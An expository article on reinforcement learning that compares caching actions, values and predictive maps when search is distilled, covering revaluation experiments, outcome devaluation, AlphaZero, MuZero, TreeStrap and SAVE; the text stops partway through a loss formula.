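# What is cached when search is distilled: action propensities, state values or predictive maps

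## Search, stored results and what it means for a goal to change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. Psychologists and neuroscientists use its mathematics to model learning in animals and people, so an agent may be a chess program or a rat in a maze. An agent can choose an action by search, also called planning or deliberation, which means simulating possible futures with a model of the world. It can also act from a cache, a stored result that it reuses without repeating the computation. Some systems combine the two. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches before each move and trains a neural network to reproduce the results of the search. Training a fast system to match the output of a slower search is called distillation.

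An agent can store several results of a search: which action to take, how good the situation is, and which situations are likely to follow. The choice of what to store makes little difference to the agent's behavior until rewards, routes or its own needs change.

### States, rewards and values

The standard description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a square of the maze or a position on the board, and an action is a move it can make there. The transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $R(s')$ is a number the agent collects on arriving in $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state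 $s$.

Most agents in this literature value early reward above late reward. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the agent slightly prefers the shorter route. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent cares only about the next reward. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

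The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Both values depend on the policy, as the superscript indicates. For example, a beginner may well lose a chess position that a grandmaster would win, so the position's value depends on who plays it.

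State values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a survey that covers both machines and brains, write it for a fixed policy as

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

The value of a state is the reward on reaching the next state plus the discounted value of that next state, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and the states those actions might lead to. Each state's value therefore depends on the values of the states that follow it. If the reward at the far end of a corridor drops, so does the value of every state from which the policy leads down that corridor.

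The equation evaluates whatever policy one puts into it, good or bad. To find the best possible policy, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s')+\gamma V^{*}(s')\right]$$

Murphy calls the fixed-policy problem "policy evaluation" and the problem with a maximum over actions "policy optimization". A value that an agent computed by policy evaluation goes out of date when the world changes, and also when the agent would now do better to act differently at later steps.

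### Why an agent stores what it has worked out

An agent that knows $T$ and $R$ can compute all of this afresh for each decision, but doing so can take a lot of computation. One method simulates many complete futures from a state and averages the resulting rewards. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the number of simulations it needs grows exponentially with the length of the futures. Another method, value iteration, applies the equation with the maximum to every state repeatedly until the values converge. Each pass takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 4 million for 4 actions and 1,000 states. Each pass also multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ an agent may need 69 passes to halve it. Tree search avoids much of this work because it simulates forward only from the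 present state, but with ten possible actions per step and a horizon of six steps, there are still a million action sequences.

A cache replaces search with a lookup. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers widely believe the brain does this too, relying in part on long-run values it computed earlier. A cache is less flexible, because a search that starts from scratch uses the agent's latest knowledge of rewards and transitions, whereas a stored result depends on the rewards, transitions and policy that held when the agent computed it. The literature calls agents that search at the moment of choice "model-based" and agents that act from stored actions or values "model-free".

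Three kinds of cache recur in both machine learning and neuroscience. A cached policy stores the probability of taking each action in each state. Cached values store the total reward the agent can expect from each state, or from each action in it. A successor representation, or predictive map, stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state from each state, with later visits discounted.

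They differ in how much the agent has to relearn after a change. An agent with a model of the world often has little to relearn, because most changes are local. If one passage closes or one outcome stops being rewarding, the agent corrects one entry in $T$ or $R$. Carvalho and colleagues contrast this with cached values, which sum reward over long stretches of the future, so one local change makes many of them wrong.

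The usual method of learning values from experience shows why the repair is slow. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$ adjusts one number:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

The bracket is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Each update changes only the value of the state that the agent has just left. Information about the end of a route therefore changes the values of earlier states only as the agent travels the route again, and a state that the agent never revisits keeps its old value.

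### A world with six states

A very small world is enough to show the differences. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) built a human experiment around such a world in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, and Carvalho and colleagues use it to explain the theory. State 1 leads to state 3, which leads to state 5, which gives a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4, which leads to state 6, which gives a reward of 1. No other state gives a reward. The learner decides only whether to start in state 1 or state 2.

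With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bellman equation gives values of 10 for state 3, 9 for state 1, 1 for state 4 and 0.9 for state 2. Both routes have the same length, so discounting scales the two starting values equally and cannot affect the choice. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 is therefore simpler. State 1 then has a value of 10 and state 2 a value of 1, so the learner should start in state 1.

Once the learner has mastered this, the experimenter changes something and starts the learner in state 3 or state 4, from which it continues to the end and sees what is different. It does not pass through state 1 or state 2 again until the final choice between them. If it could walk the full route again, ordinary updating would correct the stored value of the starting state, and a right answer would show only that the learner had relearned from new experience. Without that chance, the learner must combine an old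 fact (state 1 leads to state 3) with a new one (state 3 now ends badly) to choose correctly. Russek and colleagues stress that agents that search and agents that rely on cached values differ here in kind, not in how fast they learn. An agent that searches can choose correctly on the first attempt, while one that relies on cached values in general has to travel from the starting state to the changed part of the world before its choice can improve.

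In reward revaluation, the value of outcomes changes but the routes to them stay the same. Here, state 5 now gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives a reward of 10. A full search finds that state 1 leads through state 3 to the reward of 1 and state 2 leads through state 4 to the reward of 10, so it selects state 2.

In transition revaluation, the routes change but the value of each outcome stays the same. State 3 now leads to state 6, and state 4 leads to state 5. State 5 is still worth 10, but the path to it now goes through state 2, so a full search again selects state 2.

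Both manipulations have precedents in the maze experiments of the psychologist Edward Tolman, which Russek and colleagues recast as small grid worlds. In the latent-learning version, the agent wanders through a maze and then learns that a reward has appeared at a certain spot. The test is whether it immediately takes the shortest path there. In the detour version, the agent learns the shortest path to a reward, and then a barrier blocks that path. The test is whether the agent immediately takes the next-shortest one.

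Policy revaluation is subtler and requires a choice at a middle state. Suppose that state 4 has two exits, one to state 6, which gives a reward of 1, and one to a new state 7, which gives no reward. During learning, the best policy at state 4 is to go to state 6. Then the learner, placed in state 4, discovers that state 7 now gives a reward of 20. A full search takes the maximum at state 4, which is now 20, carries it back to state 2, and selects state 2 over state 1, which is still worth 10.

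| Situation | What the learner discovers | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | | 10 | 1 | State 1 |
| Reward revaluation | State 5 pays 1, state 6 pays 10 | 1 | 10 | State 2 |
| Transition revaluation | State 3 leads to 6, state 4 leads to 5 | 1 | 10 | State 2 |
| Policy revaluation | State 7, reachable from state 4, pays 20 | 10 | 20 | State 2 |

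Reward and transition revaluation have the same effect on the two starting values. An agent that searches should adapt equally well to both, and an agent that has only cached values for states 1 and 2 should fail equally at both. Carvalho and colleagues add that no blend of the two agents can produce a gap between the conditions, since each agent performs the same in both. Momennejad and colleagues found such a gap in people, so it needs another explanation, and a stored predictive map is the obvious candidate.

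Policy revaluation helps to answer the objection that people may simply learn new payments more readily than new routes, because the only new information in it is a payment. If the learner updates its record of rewards perfectly but keeps assuming that it will turn towards state 6 at state 4, the Bellman equation for that old policy still gives state 2 a value of 1. Only a learner that also reconsiders what it would do at state 4 arrives at 20.

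### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists used a version of this test, called outcome devaluation, long before anyone described it in terms of states and transitions. It goes back to the work of Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s. Typically, a rat first learns that pressing a lever brings food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. Finally, the experimenter gives the rat access to the lever again, now without any food delivery, and records how much it presses.

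Withholding the food in the last stage serves the same purpose as keeping the learner away from states 1 and 2. If presses still delivered food, the rat would keep getting something it no longer wanted, and ordinary learning would soon weaken the response, whatever the rat had stored. Without food, the rat can rely only on what it learned about the lever earlier and how it feels about the food now. Unrewarded pressing declines anyway, so the informative comparison is with rats that still want the food.

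If a rat presses a lever less after the food it delivers is devalued, the standard interpretation is that the rat has connected the lever to the food and the food to its current value. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed, and they call it habitual if the rat keeps pressing as much as before. Both patterns occur, with habit more likely after long training.

In the six-state world, devaluation corresponds to lowering the reward at the end of a route while leaving the route unchanged, so it is a reward revaluation. Carvalho and colleagues point out that an agent with a predictive map would pass this test as easily as one that searches, because the map already records that pressing leads to food and the agent only has to look up the food's new value. Reduced pressing is therefore weaker evidence of deliberation than it first appears. Continued pressing is also ambiguous, because it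 could come from a stored action or a stored value, neither of which the rat's large meal would have changed.

### A changed reward, a changed world and a changed need

Strictly speaking, feeding the rat changes its need for food, not the reward. The lever still works as the rat learned, and the pellets are the same. When the reward in state 5 drops from 10 to 1, the environment has changed, and the learner has to visit state 5 or be told about the change to find out. When state 3 starts to lead to state 6, the transitions between states have changed, and an agent with the same goal may have to take a different route.

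A changed need enters the Bellman equation through $R$, just as a changed payment does, so theorists can treat devaluation as a change in reward. One way to distinguish the two is to describe each state by its features and give the agent a weight for each feature. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with a person who learns some tasks while hungry and others while groggy, then faces a new one while hungry, groggy and in the mood for fun. Each café's food and coffee stay the same, but a change in the person's weights alters the value of every café, bakery and bar in town at once, including places the person has not visited since the change.

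Whether a stored policy still works after a need changes also depends on how one defines the state. If hunger is part of the state, then "at the lever and hungry" and "at the lever and full" are different entries in the cache, and a rat that has trained under both conditions can switch between them without relearning. A rat trained only while hungry has no useful entry for being full. Engineers use the same idea in what Murphy calls goal-conditioned policies, which take the current goal as an input alongside the state.

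It is useful to distinguish an agent's goal, which is what its choices or evaluations favour, from its reward, which is the signal that trained it. The two can diverge when the reward changes, and how far depends on what the agent stored. In the six-state world, an agent that acts from a cached policy will go on choosing state 1 after the payments have swapped, although state 1 now leads to the smaller one. Murphy cites the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, on which everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. Taken at face value, the hypothesis implies that an agent's goal changes whenever its reward does, but Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

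Even on this definition, choices alone are an imperfect guide to goals. After transition revaluation, an agent will start in state 1 if it still prefers a payment of 10 to a payment of 1 but its map still shows the path from state 1 ending in state 5. An agent that has stored only the habit of starting in state 1 will make the same choice.

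## Storing actions: how AlphaZero's policy head copies its search

A learner that has kept only the habit of starting in state 1 has stored just a policy. AlphaZero also stores a policy, on a large scale. Its neural network takes a board position as input and has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives a single number that estimates how the game will end. Training makes the policy head reproduce the result of AlphaZero's search, and the search uses the policy head to decide which moves to examine first.

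The method comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-only program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with few changes in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

### One training cycle

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, starting with random network parameters and no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, using 800 simulations in training. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to another position. For every move $a$ in every position $s$ of the tree, the program keeps a prior probability $P(s,a)$ from the policy head, a visit count $N(s,a)$ and an average value $Q(s,a)$.

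Each simulation begins at the root and selects one move after another. The selection rule, which researchers call PUCT, appears in full in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill and colleagues, 2020). In each position the program selects the move with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through the move, so the rule favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant $c$. The bonus is larger for moves that the policy head rated as more probable. It grows slowly as the search visits other moves from the same position and shrinks with each visit to the move itself. With $c=1$ and 100 simulations so far, an untried move with a policy-head probability of 0.2 has a bonus of 2, which outweighs almost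 any difference in $Q$, because game results run only from −1 to 1. If nine of those simulations had gone through the move, its bonus would be 0.2.

Selection continues until the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The policy head gives priors for the moves available there, and the value head gives an estimate $v$. If the game is over in that position, the program uses the game's result instead. The program then goes back along the path (backup). It adds 1 to the visit count of every move on the path and updates each $Q$ to the average of all the evaluations below that move, reversing the sign where the opponent is to play.

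After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most visited move. At $\tau=1$, each move's probability is its share of the visits. In training, AlphaZero picks its moves at random with these probabilities, which keeps the games varied. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

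At the end of the game, the rules give a result $z$ of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or 1 for a win. Every position from the game becomes a training example, consisting of the position, the search probabilities $\pi$ computed there and the result $z$. The program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)+\kappa\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared error trains the value head to predict the result. The last term discourages large parameters, and $\kappa$ sets its strength. Only the middle term directly trains the policy head's output $p$. It is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$, the distribution of visits at the root. The network computes $p$ by applying a softmax to a raw score for each move, and the slope of the middle term with respect to the score of move $a$ is $p(a)-\pi(a)$. A training step therefore raises the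 score of any move whose share of visits was larger than $p(a)$ and lowers the score of any move whose share was smaller.

AlphaZero always plays its next games with the latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours, with 44 million games and 700,000 updates, each on 4,096 positions.

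### Why copying a search improves the policy

The policy head improves by copying the search because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy head that guided it. The prior decides where the search looks first. As simulations accumulate, the bonus counts for less and $Q$ for more, so the visits shift towards the moves that look best after searching several moves ahead. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's search as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes in a policy and returns a better one. Training the network on the better policy gives the next search a better starting point.

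The starting choice in the six-state world shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the rewards of 10 and 1 are rescaled to 1 and 0.1 to match the scale of game results, and each simulation returns the exact value of its route. Let $c=1$, let untried options have a value of 0, and let ties go to the option with the higher prior. An untrained policy head gives each start a probability of 0.5. PUCT then gives 785 of 800 simulations to state 1 and 15 to state 2, so the policy target is 98% and 2%. If the network reproduces this target exactly, the next search spends all 800 simulations on state 1.

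AlphaGo Zero offers some evidence that copying a search can work better than copying human experts. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught one and played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The comparison tested each network together with search, so it does not show how much of the gain was stored in the policy head.

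Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published a very similar method, expert iteration, in 2017. The search acts as the expert, and a network learns to imitate it and then guides the next round of search. They applied the method to the board game Hex and, according to Silver and colleagues, improved on the best earlier programs. Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) report in *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* that Anthony and his co-authors compared the network to fast, intuitive thinking and the search to slow, deliberate thinking, the two systems of a well-known theory in psychology. This is an analogy, and the Hex results are not evidence about whether brains learn this way.

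A search must be long enough to give the policy head good training targets, but longer searches leave time for fewer episodes. Moerland and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero's algorithm a fixed amount of computing time on three small control tasks, and an intermediate number of simulations per step did best on all three. The best number was eight for balancing a pole on a cart, and 32 for getting a car up a hill and for steering a car to a goal. On the steering task, an agent with 16 simulations per step completed 750 episodes, but its policy settled early on a worse solution, which the researchers attribute to unstable training targets. With 128 simulations, the agent completed only 93 episodes and learned too slowly. The researchers ran each setting three times, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

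### The search as a compromise between old policy and new values

Grill and colleagues showed what the visit counts approximate. Methods that improve a policy without any search often do so in limited steps. They look for a policy with a higher expected value but add a penalty for moving too far from the current one, which keeps learning stable. Researchers call this regularised policy optimisation. DeepMind's engineers designed PUCT by hand and independently of that work, yet the visit distribution it produces is close to the solution of such a problem:

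$$\bar\pi=\arg\max_{y}\left[\sum_a Q(s,a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P,y)\right],\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

Here $y$ is a candidate policy, $N$ is the total number of simulations and $|A|$ is the number of moves. The sum is the expected value of choosing moves with probabilities $y$. Without the penalty, the solution would put all the probability on the move with the highest $Q$. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P,y)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$, which measures how far $y$ departs from the prior. It grows without limit as $y(a)$ approaches zero for any move with nonzero prior probability, so the exact solution always gives such moves some probability.

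The weight $\lambda_N$ falls as the search gets longer. With two options and $c=1$, it is 0.32 after 5 simulations and 0.035 after 800. A short search therefore returns a policy close to the one it started with, while a long search follows the values it found. In the six-state world, solving the equation for the untrained policy gives state 1 a probability of 98%, which matches its 785 visits out of 800.

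Visit counts are whole numbers, so they can only approximate the solution. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, the error for any move would be at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. That bound is 3.5 percentage points with 30 moves and 800 simulations, but 74 points with 18 moves and 5 simulations, which guarantees very little.

Grill and colleagues tested whether the approximation matters by replacing the visit counts with the exact solution. They used a scaled-down version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of its environment instead of a supplied one. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, with 5 simulations per step, the modified agent learned faster and reached clearly higher scores, mostly because the policy head was trained on the exact solution. With 50 simulations, changing the training target made no noticeable difference, and the small remaining gain came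 from using the solution inside the search. When a search is short, then, its visit counts leave out some of the information about the moves that the policy head could learn from.

### What the visit counts leave out

The search computes a value for every move it tries, but these values affect the policy target only through how the simulations are distributed among the moves. Adding the same amount to every $Q$ leaves the solution of Grill and colleagues' equation unchanged, because the probabilities in $y$ always sum to 1. A position where every move loses can therefore produce the same target as one where every move wins. After training on such targets, the policy head can rank the moves, but its output doesn't show whether the best one is good.

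The target also omits the reasons for the ranking. A search of 800 simulations may evaluate hundreds of positions, but only the visit counts at the root become the policy target. The rest of the tree is discarded, including the replies the search considered and the position that made a promising move look bad. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues follow one AlphaZero search from a chess match as it grows from 100 simulations to a million. The program considered advancing a pawn to c6 but in the end advanced another to d5. Had this been a training game, the target would have recorded how the visits divided between the two moves, but not the continuations that led the search to prefer d5.

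A low visit count is also ambiguous, because the search may have found a strong reply to the move, or it may have barely explored the move because the policy head gave it so little probability. Grill and colleagues point out that training can improve the policy only for moves that the search has tried at least once, and that some moves would need a very large number of simulations to get even one visit. They add that after a search finds a very good continuation, the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it.

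Other kinds of storage keep some of this information. AlphaZero's value head learns how good a position is, and a method called SAVE trains a network on the action values that the search found.

### Training for the score instead of the copy

Training the network to copy the search may not be the best way to make it play well. *AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) kept the network and the search unchanged but dropped the loss that ties the network's outputs to the search probabilities and the results. Instead, it trained the network directly to maximize the total score of an episode.

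The search consists of discrete choices, so ordinary gradient training cannot differentiate through it. Martin and Sandholm used evolution strategies instead. The method adds a random perturbation to all the network's parameters and runs an episode, then runs another with the opposite perturbation and compares the two scores. Many workers do this in parallel with different perturbations, and the parameters move in the directions that scored better. The network receives no information about which move was good in which position.

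The comparison covered five single-agent tasks: collecting targets on a grid, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, finding a short tour of 20 cities, placing facilities, and choosing points that lie far apart. Training for score achieved higher scores on all five. On the tour and the spread-out points, it also reduced the policy head's disagreement with the search about as much as standard training did, although nothing in the objective required it. The disagreement hardly fell on facility placement, and did not fall noticeably on the grid or in Sokoban.

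On those three tasks, the network guided the search to better results without learning to predict the search's choices. The most likely explanation is that the best prior for a search does not always predict those choices. It may, for example, direct simulations to moves that need checking. A policy head trained in this way is part of a planning system, and its probabilities are not a reliable summary of what the whole system prefers.

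The experiments were small, with hidden layers of only 16 units, 8 simulations per search and four hours per run. They used Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed to learn from few simulations, so the weakness of visit counts in short searches does not by itself explain the result. Martin and Sandholm did not test two-player games, where AlphaZero had its greatest successes, and the finding may not extend to networks as large as AlphaZero's.

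### The six-state world after a change

Suppose that the policy head has learned from the first search in the six-state world and gives state 1 a probability of 0.98. An agent that acts from this policy without searching still starts in state 1 with probability 0.98 after reward, transition or policy revaluation, because the stored probability contains no information about rewards or transitions. It then collects 1 instead of 10 after reward or transition revaluation, and 10 instead of 20 after policy revaluation.

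Further training from states 3 and 4 does not repair this choice. In reward and transition revaluation, each of these states has only one exit, so every search puts all its visits on that exit and the policy term of the loss produces no change. In policy revaluation, state 4 has two exits, and searches from it shift the stored preference from state 6 to state 7. The agent then chooses correctly at state 4 but seldom gets there, because it still starts in state 1. This assumes that each state has its own entry. In a neural network, states share parameters, so an update at state 4 may also shift the preference at the start, though not necessarily in the right direction.

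AlphaZero's designers trained a separate network for each game, and Aske Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), a book on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. But a new game changes the board, the pieces and the aim all at once, so this is weak evidence of what a stored policy does when only the reward changes.

To correct the preference at the start, the agent must run a search from the starting choice, using a model that already includes the new payments or routes. It can simulate the trips instead of traveling either route to the end, whereas an agent that learns values only from experience would need real trips.

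The search must also try state 2. If the settings are the same as before, the stored preference is 98% for state 1 and 2% for state 2, and the model has been updated, the first 99 simulations after reward or transition revaluation go to state 1, which is now worth 0.1. The 100th tries state 2 and finds a value of 1, and the rest go there too. The new target is 12% for state 1 and 88% for state 2, so the preference reverses once the network has learned from this one search. But if the stored probability of state 2 had fallen to 0.2%, none of the 800 simulations would reach state 2, and the resulting target would strengthen the outdated preference.

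Policy revaluation is harder to correct because state 1 is worth the same as before, so its $Q$ does not steer the search toward state 2. Starting from the 98% preference, the search would need about 2,600 simulations to try state 2 once. It would then have to overcome another stored preference at state 4, unless earlier searches from that state had already changed it.

Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the root of every training search, which reduced the risk that a move would never get a visit. With enough searches, the noise will sometimes raise a neglected move's prior enough for the search to test it. Even then the correction is gradual, because the network has to learn from the new targets over many updates. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the most recent iteration or iterations of self-play, so any targets from before the search changed its choice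 would keep pulling the policy head towards the old move until newer games replaced them.

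## Storing values: what AlphaZero's value head learns

AlphaZero's value head learns only from the outcomes of self-play games, whereas its policy head learns to reproduce the search. The search also computes position values, which some other systems store. Whether a system learns from game outcomes or search values affects how soon its stored values become accurate again after rewards or routes change.

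### Learning from results

The value head is trained to predict the game's result $z$ from the perspective of the player to move. The squared error $(z-v)^2$ is smallest when $v$ equals the average result. If AlphaZero reaches a position ten times and wins six of the games, draws three and loses one, the best value is 0.5. Five wins and five draws would also give 0.5, so the value does not show how likely each result is. AlphaGo Zero predicted the probability of winning, but Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero needed the expected outcome because chess and shogi allow draws.

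Search influences the value head's estimate only through the moves it selects. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that because the program searches while it plays itself, its new games are slightly better than the older ones in its training data, and the network learns from their results. In the terms of the Bellman equation, the value head performs policy evaluation, where the policy is the network together with its 800 simulations per move. A position that the value head rates as winning may therefore be too hard for the policy head to win on its own.

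The search also estimates the value of the position, and one can train on that estimate directly. Moerland and colleagues did this in their control tasks, using the visit-weighted average of the root's $Q$ values. In the six-state world with rescaled rewards, where the first search gave 785 visits to state 1 and 15 to state 2, this target is $(785\times1+15\times0.1)/800$, or about 0.98. AlphaZero's target for the same decision would be 1 in the games that start in state 1 and 0.1 in the few that start in state 2. These targets have the same average as the search's estimate, but each is a single noisy sample.

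### When MuZero uses the search's values

MuZero, the relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model, can train on values from its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give its value target as

$$z_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\nu_{t+n}$$

The first $n$ terms are rewards the agent received. The last term, $\nu_{t+n}$, is the value the search computed $n$ steps later, and it stands in for all rewards after that. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the target for one estimate contains another estimate.

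MuZero uses this formula only for Atari games, with $n=10$ and $\gamma=0.997$. For Go, chess and shogi, Schrittwieser and colleagues bootstrap "directly to the end of the game", so the target is the final result, as in AlphaZero. MuZero's value head therefore learns from search values only in Atari. A more data-efficient variant, MuZero Reanalyze, doesn't store search values either. It searches old positions again to get fresh policy targets, but replaces $\nu$ with the output of a recent copy of the network and shortens $n$ to 5. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) applied a similar target to Go, with $n=25$, and reported that the value overfitted less and training needed fewer games. Here too, search affects the value mainly through the moves it selects.

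Atari games can last 108,000 frames, so waiting for the final score would be slow. MuZero instead sends stretches of 200 moves to training while the game is still going on. Its targets use the search value ten steps ahead, so they may contain the network's own mistakes. At $\gamma=0.997$ that value keeps 97% of its weight, and it makes up the whole target when the agent scores no points in those ten steps. The search averages many outputs of the value head, so random errors tend to cancel, but an error shared by the whole region of the tree will pass into the next round of training. A game's final result doesn't contain such errors, but it does reflect every later blunder.

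The two targets also respond differently to a change in rewards. AlphaZero's value head can learn about new rules for winning only from games that end under them. In MuZero's Atari version, the search value may shift as soon as the learned model predicts the new reward, before the agent plays on and collects it.

When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, the rules supply the score, but MuZero's search uses the network's value even for finished games. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not train MuZero's reward predictions for board games, so in those games the value head is the only part of the search that distinguishes won positions from lost ones. If the definition of winning changed, editing the rules would correct the score at the end of every game AlphaZero simulates, whereas MuZero would have to relearn its values.

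### Storing evaluations before AlphaZero

The idea of storing a search's evaluation is about sixty years older than MuZero. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) showed that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote it. One of Samuel's methods was to cache the evaluations of positions the program often met, which saved time and let later searches that reached those positions look further ahead.

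Samuel's other method adjusted a general evaluation function, a formula that scores any position from features of the board. The program searched, made its move, waited for the reply and searched again. It then shifted its evaluation of the first position towards the value from the second search. Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009) write in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* that Samuel held the program back by tying these evaluations to the advantage in pieces rather than to who eventually won.

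Each round of storing search values extends the reach of the next search, as long as the evaluation function can represent what the search found. If the new function matches the result of a search $D$ moves deep with the old one, then a search of depth $k$ that uses the new function to evaluate its final positions is equivalent to a search of depth $k+D$ with the old function.

Samuel's update discards almost everything else in the tree, and it depends on the opponent's reply, so an opponent's blunder distorts it. Veness and colleagues proposed two remedies. RootStrap moves the evaluation of the current position towards the value of the search from that position, without waiting for a reply. TreeStrap does the same for every position inside the search tree, so it also trains the evaluation function on positions that a search must evaluate but that sensible players rarely reach.

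"Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search" tested TreeStrap and related methods in Meep, a chess program whose evaluation function was a weighted sum of 1,812 features. The weights started at small random values and were learned only from self-play. Some versions used minimax, which examines every line to a fixed depth. Others used alpha-beta, which searches deeper in the same time by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move. For most positions, alpha-beta gives only a bound on the value. If the search establishes an upper bound of 2 and the evaluation function gives the position 3, TreeStrap lowers the score. If the function gives it 1, TreeStrap makes no change because the score is already within the bound.

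| Training method | Evaluation it adjusts | Value it moves towards | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 250 |
| TD-Leaf, a refinement of Samuel's method | End of the expected line of play | Search after the next moves | 1068 |
| RootStrap, alpha-beta | Current position | Search from that position | 1362 |
| TreeStrap, minimax | Every position in the tree | Same search | 1807 |
| TreeStrap, alpha-beta | Every position in the tree | Bounds from the same search | 2157 |

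The ratings come from a tournament of about 16,000 games between versions of Meep, and they are not comparable with human ratings. With alpha-beta, storing the whole tree instead of only its root raised the rating by 795 points. The shallower minimax search, with its whole tree stored, rated 445 points higher than alpha-beta with only the root stored. Meep later won 13 of 15 games against international masters. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) notes that earlier work of this kind had stored whole trees only in linear functions of features, as Meep does.

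### SAVE: storing a value for every action

AlphaZero's value head and Meep's evaluation function both score positions, whereas Search with Amortized Value Estimates (SAVE) stores a value for each action. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues designed it for agents that can run only a handful of simulations per decision (*Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, 2019). SAVE amortises search, meaning it reuses the computation, by training a network on the resulting values so that later searches can start from them.

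The network gives an estimate $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for every action. The search treats this estimate as if it were the result of one earlier simulation of that action, so every visit count $N$ starts at 1. After $m$ real simulations of the action, with returns $R_1$ to $R_m$, the search's estimate is the average of all $m+1$ numbers:

$$Q(s,a)=\frac{Q_\theta(s,a)+R_1+R_2+\dots+R_m}{m+1}$$

If the network rates an action at 0.8 and the first simulation of it returns 0, the estimate falls to 0.4. After three such simulations it is 0.2. An action the search never tries keeps its stored value. The search chooses what to simulate next by adding an exploration bonus to each estimate. This bonus depends only on visit counts, while AlphaZero's also depends on the policy head. The search uses the highest $Q_\theta$ in a new state as that state's value.

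After the search the agent usually takes the action with the highest value among those it tried, and now and then a random one. It saves the experience together with the search's final values for all the actions. Training then reduces a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_Q\mathcal{L}_Q+\beta_A\mathcal{L}_A,\qquad \mathcal{L}_A=-\sum_a p_{\text{search}}(a)\log p_\theta(a)$$

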